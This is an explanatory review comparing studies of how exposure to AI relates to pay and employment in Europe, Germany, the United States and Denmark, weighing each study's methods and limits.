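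Exposure to AI was associated with little change in relative pay. On Webb's score, the same 25-place difference was associated with a change of 0.03 centiles in the pay ranking, with a margin of error of about 0.3 either way. On Felten's score, exposed occupations fell by about 0.3 centiles, a result that is only marginally significant. Changes were larger in some subgroups, with greater exposure associated with a fall of 1.3 centiles among occupations with the least educated workers (on Felten's score) and a rise of 0.9 centiles among those with the most educated (on Webb's).

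These estimates are less precise than they look because they measure people's places in a pay ranking, and the underlying survey records pay only in tenths of the distribution. If everyone in the top tenth got a 20 per cent raise and nobody else did, the ranking would stay the same. The study is therefore better at detecting when one occupation's pay overtakes another's than when the gap between them widens.

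Albanesi and colleagues consider several reasons why employment might grow without a rise in pay. Collective agreements could keep relative wages rigid. More people could have trained for exposed occupations, though university enrolments don't support this. Changes in workers' education, age and sex could hide a rise in pay, but they found no sign of this. They couldn't check for changes in skills that the survey doesn't record, and exposed occupations may have taken on less skilled workers as they grew, as growing German occupations did before 2010.

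### Two studies of German workers

Both German studies followed individual workers through social insurance records, and both found that pay grew faster in exposed occupations.

Engberg and colleagues studied full-time workers aged 20 to 60 in 365 detailed occupations. Between 2010 and 2017, each additional point on their exposure index was associated with about 3.5 per cent more pay growth, and each additional point on Webb's robot score with about 1.6 per cent less. When they compared people in the same establishment, the figures were 5 per cent more and 2 per cent less.

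They then tested whether a person's pay rose as AI improved in areas relevant to the job. Each additional point of exposure was associated with 0.9 per cent higher pay, or 1.7 per cent for people who stayed in the same occupation and establishment. New recruits can't explain the second figure, since it covers only people who stayed. But pay may have been growing steadily for other reasons in the occupations that gained exposure fastest, and the equation's constant for each occupation doesn't remove such trends.

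The direction of the association also varied between occupational groups. Higher exposure went with higher pay for technicians, clerical staff, and service and sales workers, but with lower pay for professionals and machine operators. The published version of the study, *Artificial intelligence, tasks, skills and wages* (Engberg, Koch and colleagues, 2025), again reports a positive association overall that differs between occupational groups.

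Özgul and colleagues followed about 3 million workers from 2012 to 2019 and measured exposure to AI with Webb's score. Wages grew 2.3 percentage points more over the seven years in occupations that were one standard deviation more exposed. The association was strongest in routine office work, at 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 points in analytical work. Exposed workers were slightly more likely to end up out of work or in marginal jobs, but the difference was less than 0.01 percentage points in the estimate with the most controls. The departure of weaker workers therefore probably explains very little of the wage growth.

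The study adjusts for starting pay by comparing people who earned the same in 2012, which could exaggerate the association. A specialist who earned only as much as a clerk that year may have had an unusually bad year, and their pay is likely to recover. Because exposed occupations tend to pay more, this recovery would look like an effect of AI. The estimate stayed similar when Özgul and colleagues compared people within the same broad occupation, so recovery is less likely to explain the whole association.

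| | Albanesi and colleagues | Engberg and colleagues | Özgul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 16 European countries | Germany | Germany |
| Years | 2011–2019 | 2010–2017 | 2012–2019 |
| Pay measure | Average rank of an occupation in a sector | Individual daily pay | Individual wage growth |
| Exposure score | Felten's and Webb's | Yearly index based on abilities | Webb's |
| Relation to pay | None, or slightly negative | Positive | Positive |

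These results need not conflict with those of the European study, which includes Germany among its 16 countries. The German studies follow workers, so they leave out new recruits, who tend to hold down average pay in growing occupations. They also measure pay in money instead of ranks, so they can detect a gap that widens without changing the order.

The two German studies differ on who gained. Özgul and colleagues found a positive association between AI exposure and pay in analytical work, while Engberg and colleagues found a negative one among professionals. Analytical work and professional jobs overlap but are not the same group, and the two exposure scores probably rank occupations very differently. Özgul and colleagues compare patents with job descriptions, while Engberg and colleagues build on Felten's method, whose ranking has little in common with Webb's.

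American results from before 2022 were no clearer. According to the reviews in these papers, Felten and colleagues found small wage gains in exposed occupations, while Acemoglu, Autor and others (2022) studied job advertisements and found no effect on occupational pay.

### American payroll records to June 2026

The August 2026 version of the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues has some of the most recent evidence. It uses records from ADP, a payroll company, for a fixed set of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026.

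After November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

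Average base pay, adjusted for inflation, grew at much the same rate whatever the workers' age or exposure to AI. But if firms hire fewer beginners, average pay across all ages should go up even if nobody gets a raise. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10 per cent of the sample. If they make up 10 per cent of an exposed occupation and earn 40 per cent less than their colleagues, a 19 per cent fall in their number raises average pay by only about 0.7 per cent. The loss of young workers could therefore hide only a small fall in pay.

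Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew more slowly in jobs more exposed to AI. This is the clearest sign of a pay penalty in the data, but the slower growth appears at all ages, while the employment gap appears only among the young, so the two may have different causes. The researchers found no obvious relation between exposure and starting pay for young recruits. But firms that hire fewer people may choose better candidates, so starting pay could stay the same while pay for a given level of skill falls.

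The study describes the pay differences as small compared with the gap of about 20 percentage points in employment. By that standard, a 3 per cent difference would also be small, though it would exceed the 2.3 points that Özgul and colleagues found over seven years. The figures also cover only base pay, so they would miss cuts to bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, which matter most in highly paid, exposed occupations.

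It is also unclear how much of the employment gap AI caused. Exposed occupations grew unusually fast during the pandemic, though by November 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier position. Young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations have an estimated employment shortfall of 18 per cent relative to those in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the shortfall to 9 per cent. This could mean that something other than AI hurt graduates' employment, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge taught at university. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

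Data on how people use Claude give some support to the view that AI affects employment. In occupations where people had Claude do more of the tasks for them, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 10 per cent for each additional standard deviation of such use. There was no similar decline in occupations where people mostly used Claude to help them do the tasks themselves.

### Chatbot users in Denmark

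In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured AI use directly. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. They linked the responses to official records of monthly earnings and hours up to December 2024.

Chatbot users earned more than non-users in the same occupation with similar personal traits. The difference was about 9 per cent if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4 per cent if it did not. But they had earned this much more before ChatGPT existed. To remove such lasting differences, Humlum and Vestergaard used a difference-in-differences estimate:

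effect = (change in users' pay) − (change in non-users' pay)

If users' pay rises from 109 to 114 and non-users' pay from 100 to 105, both groups gain 5 points and the estimated effect is zero, even though users earn more throughout. The study uses the logarithm of pay and also controls for earlier trends. Its estimate was very close to zero, and the margin of error rules out average effects larger than 2 per cent in either direction.

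Light use doesn't explain the result, because Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay even among daily chatbot users, people who started using chatbots within a year of ChatGPT's launch, or people who reported saving more than an hour a day. They also found none among software developers and marketing staff, who negotiate pay individually and reported some of the largest time savings.

A limit of 2 per cent over two years is consistent with the earlier German estimate, because a gain of 2.3 points over seven years is only about 0.7 points over two. The Danish study also differs from the German one in that it compares people within an occupation, so it would miss a fall in pay that affected users and non-users equally.

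Humlum and Vestergaard give two reasons to think that pay did not fall generally across the 11 occupations they studied. First, these occupations kept a stable share of about 20 per cent of all Danish earnings and hours. Second, in their model of the labour market, people who adopt chatbots can affect other people's pay only if the adopters' own pay or their employers' demand for labour changes, and neither changed. The second argument is weaker if employers act before they adopt anything, for instance by hiring fewer juniors because they expect AI to do the work.

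That possibility matters for the American results too. Young people's employment also declined in exposed Danish occupations, but the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. If chatbots had directly replaced young workers, the losses should have been largest there.

Chatbot users were more likely to change occupation after 2022, and those who did had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other employed workers. They were too few to change the average for users. Part of their gain probably comes from finding a better job, which tends to raise pay with or without AI.

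### Returns to experience in the United States

Evidence from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas suggests that average wage growth across occupations exposed to AI may combine gains and losses. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis (2026) divided occupations by their experience premium, the extra pay of experienced workers compared with beginners. More exposure to AI went with slower wage growth where the premium was very low, but with wage growth 0.2 percentage points faster in occupations at the 90th percentile of the premium.

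Davis attributes this to the kind of knowledge each job requires. AI can replace beginners who mostly know what textbooks contain, but it makes people with practical experience more productive. In occupations where experience adds little, it can replace both beginners and experienced workers. The estimates fit this explanation, although experience premiums may also be higher in professions where pay was growing for other reasons.

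The bank's figures for industries show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. The Dallas Express, a news outlet, reports that average weekly pay has risen by 7.5 per cent nationwide since autumn 2022, by 8.5 per cent in the industries most exposed to AI and by 16.7 per cent in computer systems design. Davis, quoted in Fortune (2026), argues that both wages and employment should fall if AI were simply automating jobs.

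That argument is too strong. In Autor and Thompson's account, automation can raise pay and reduce employment in the same occupation if it removes the easier tasks. Average pay can also rise because firms hire fewer beginners. In another Dallas Fed analysis, *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) found that exposure was related to falling employment only among younger workers. Under the earlier example's assumptions about young workers' pay and numbers, that fall would raise average pay by 0.7 per cent, most of the exposed industries' 1-point lead.

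The loss of young workers can't explain all of the 9-point lead in computer systems design. Even if every worker aged 22 to 25 left, average pay in the example would rise by only about 4 per cent. Demand for people who build AI systems is one plausible reason for the rest, but that is different from AI raising pay in the jobs it can perform.

### How quickly pay should respond

The Danish earnings data cover two years after ChatGPT's release, and the American payroll data cover about three and a half. In West Germany, pay grew about 1 point a year more slowly in occupations that stayed routine than in those that changed most. At that pace, a gap would reach about 2 points in the Danish period and 3 to 4 points in the American one. The Danish study could barely detect a 2-point gap.

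Time alone doesn't explain the weak response, though. People can't easily change occupation in the short run, so a sudden fall in demand should at first lower pay more than employment, but in the American data employment moved first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that wages may be slow to adjust, or that AI may be removing both expert and inexpert tasks, with opposite effects on pay. Firms can also shrink without cutting anyone's pay by hiring fewer graduates, who can look for work elsewhere.

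If wages are just slow to adjust, a penalty should appear first in the starting pay of equally skilled recruits, because employers can more easily offer a newcomer less than cut an existing salary. If AI is removing both kinds of task, average pay may stay flat for years while individual workers gain or lose a lot. In Freund and Mann's simulation of language models, average and individual pay differed in a similar way.

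The technology has also changed faster than most of the exposure scores. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI systems solved 4.4 per cent of the problems in a software engineering benchmark in 2023 and 71.7 per cent in 2024. GPT-4's ratings describe what language models could do near the start of that change, and the Danish earnings records end in December 2024.
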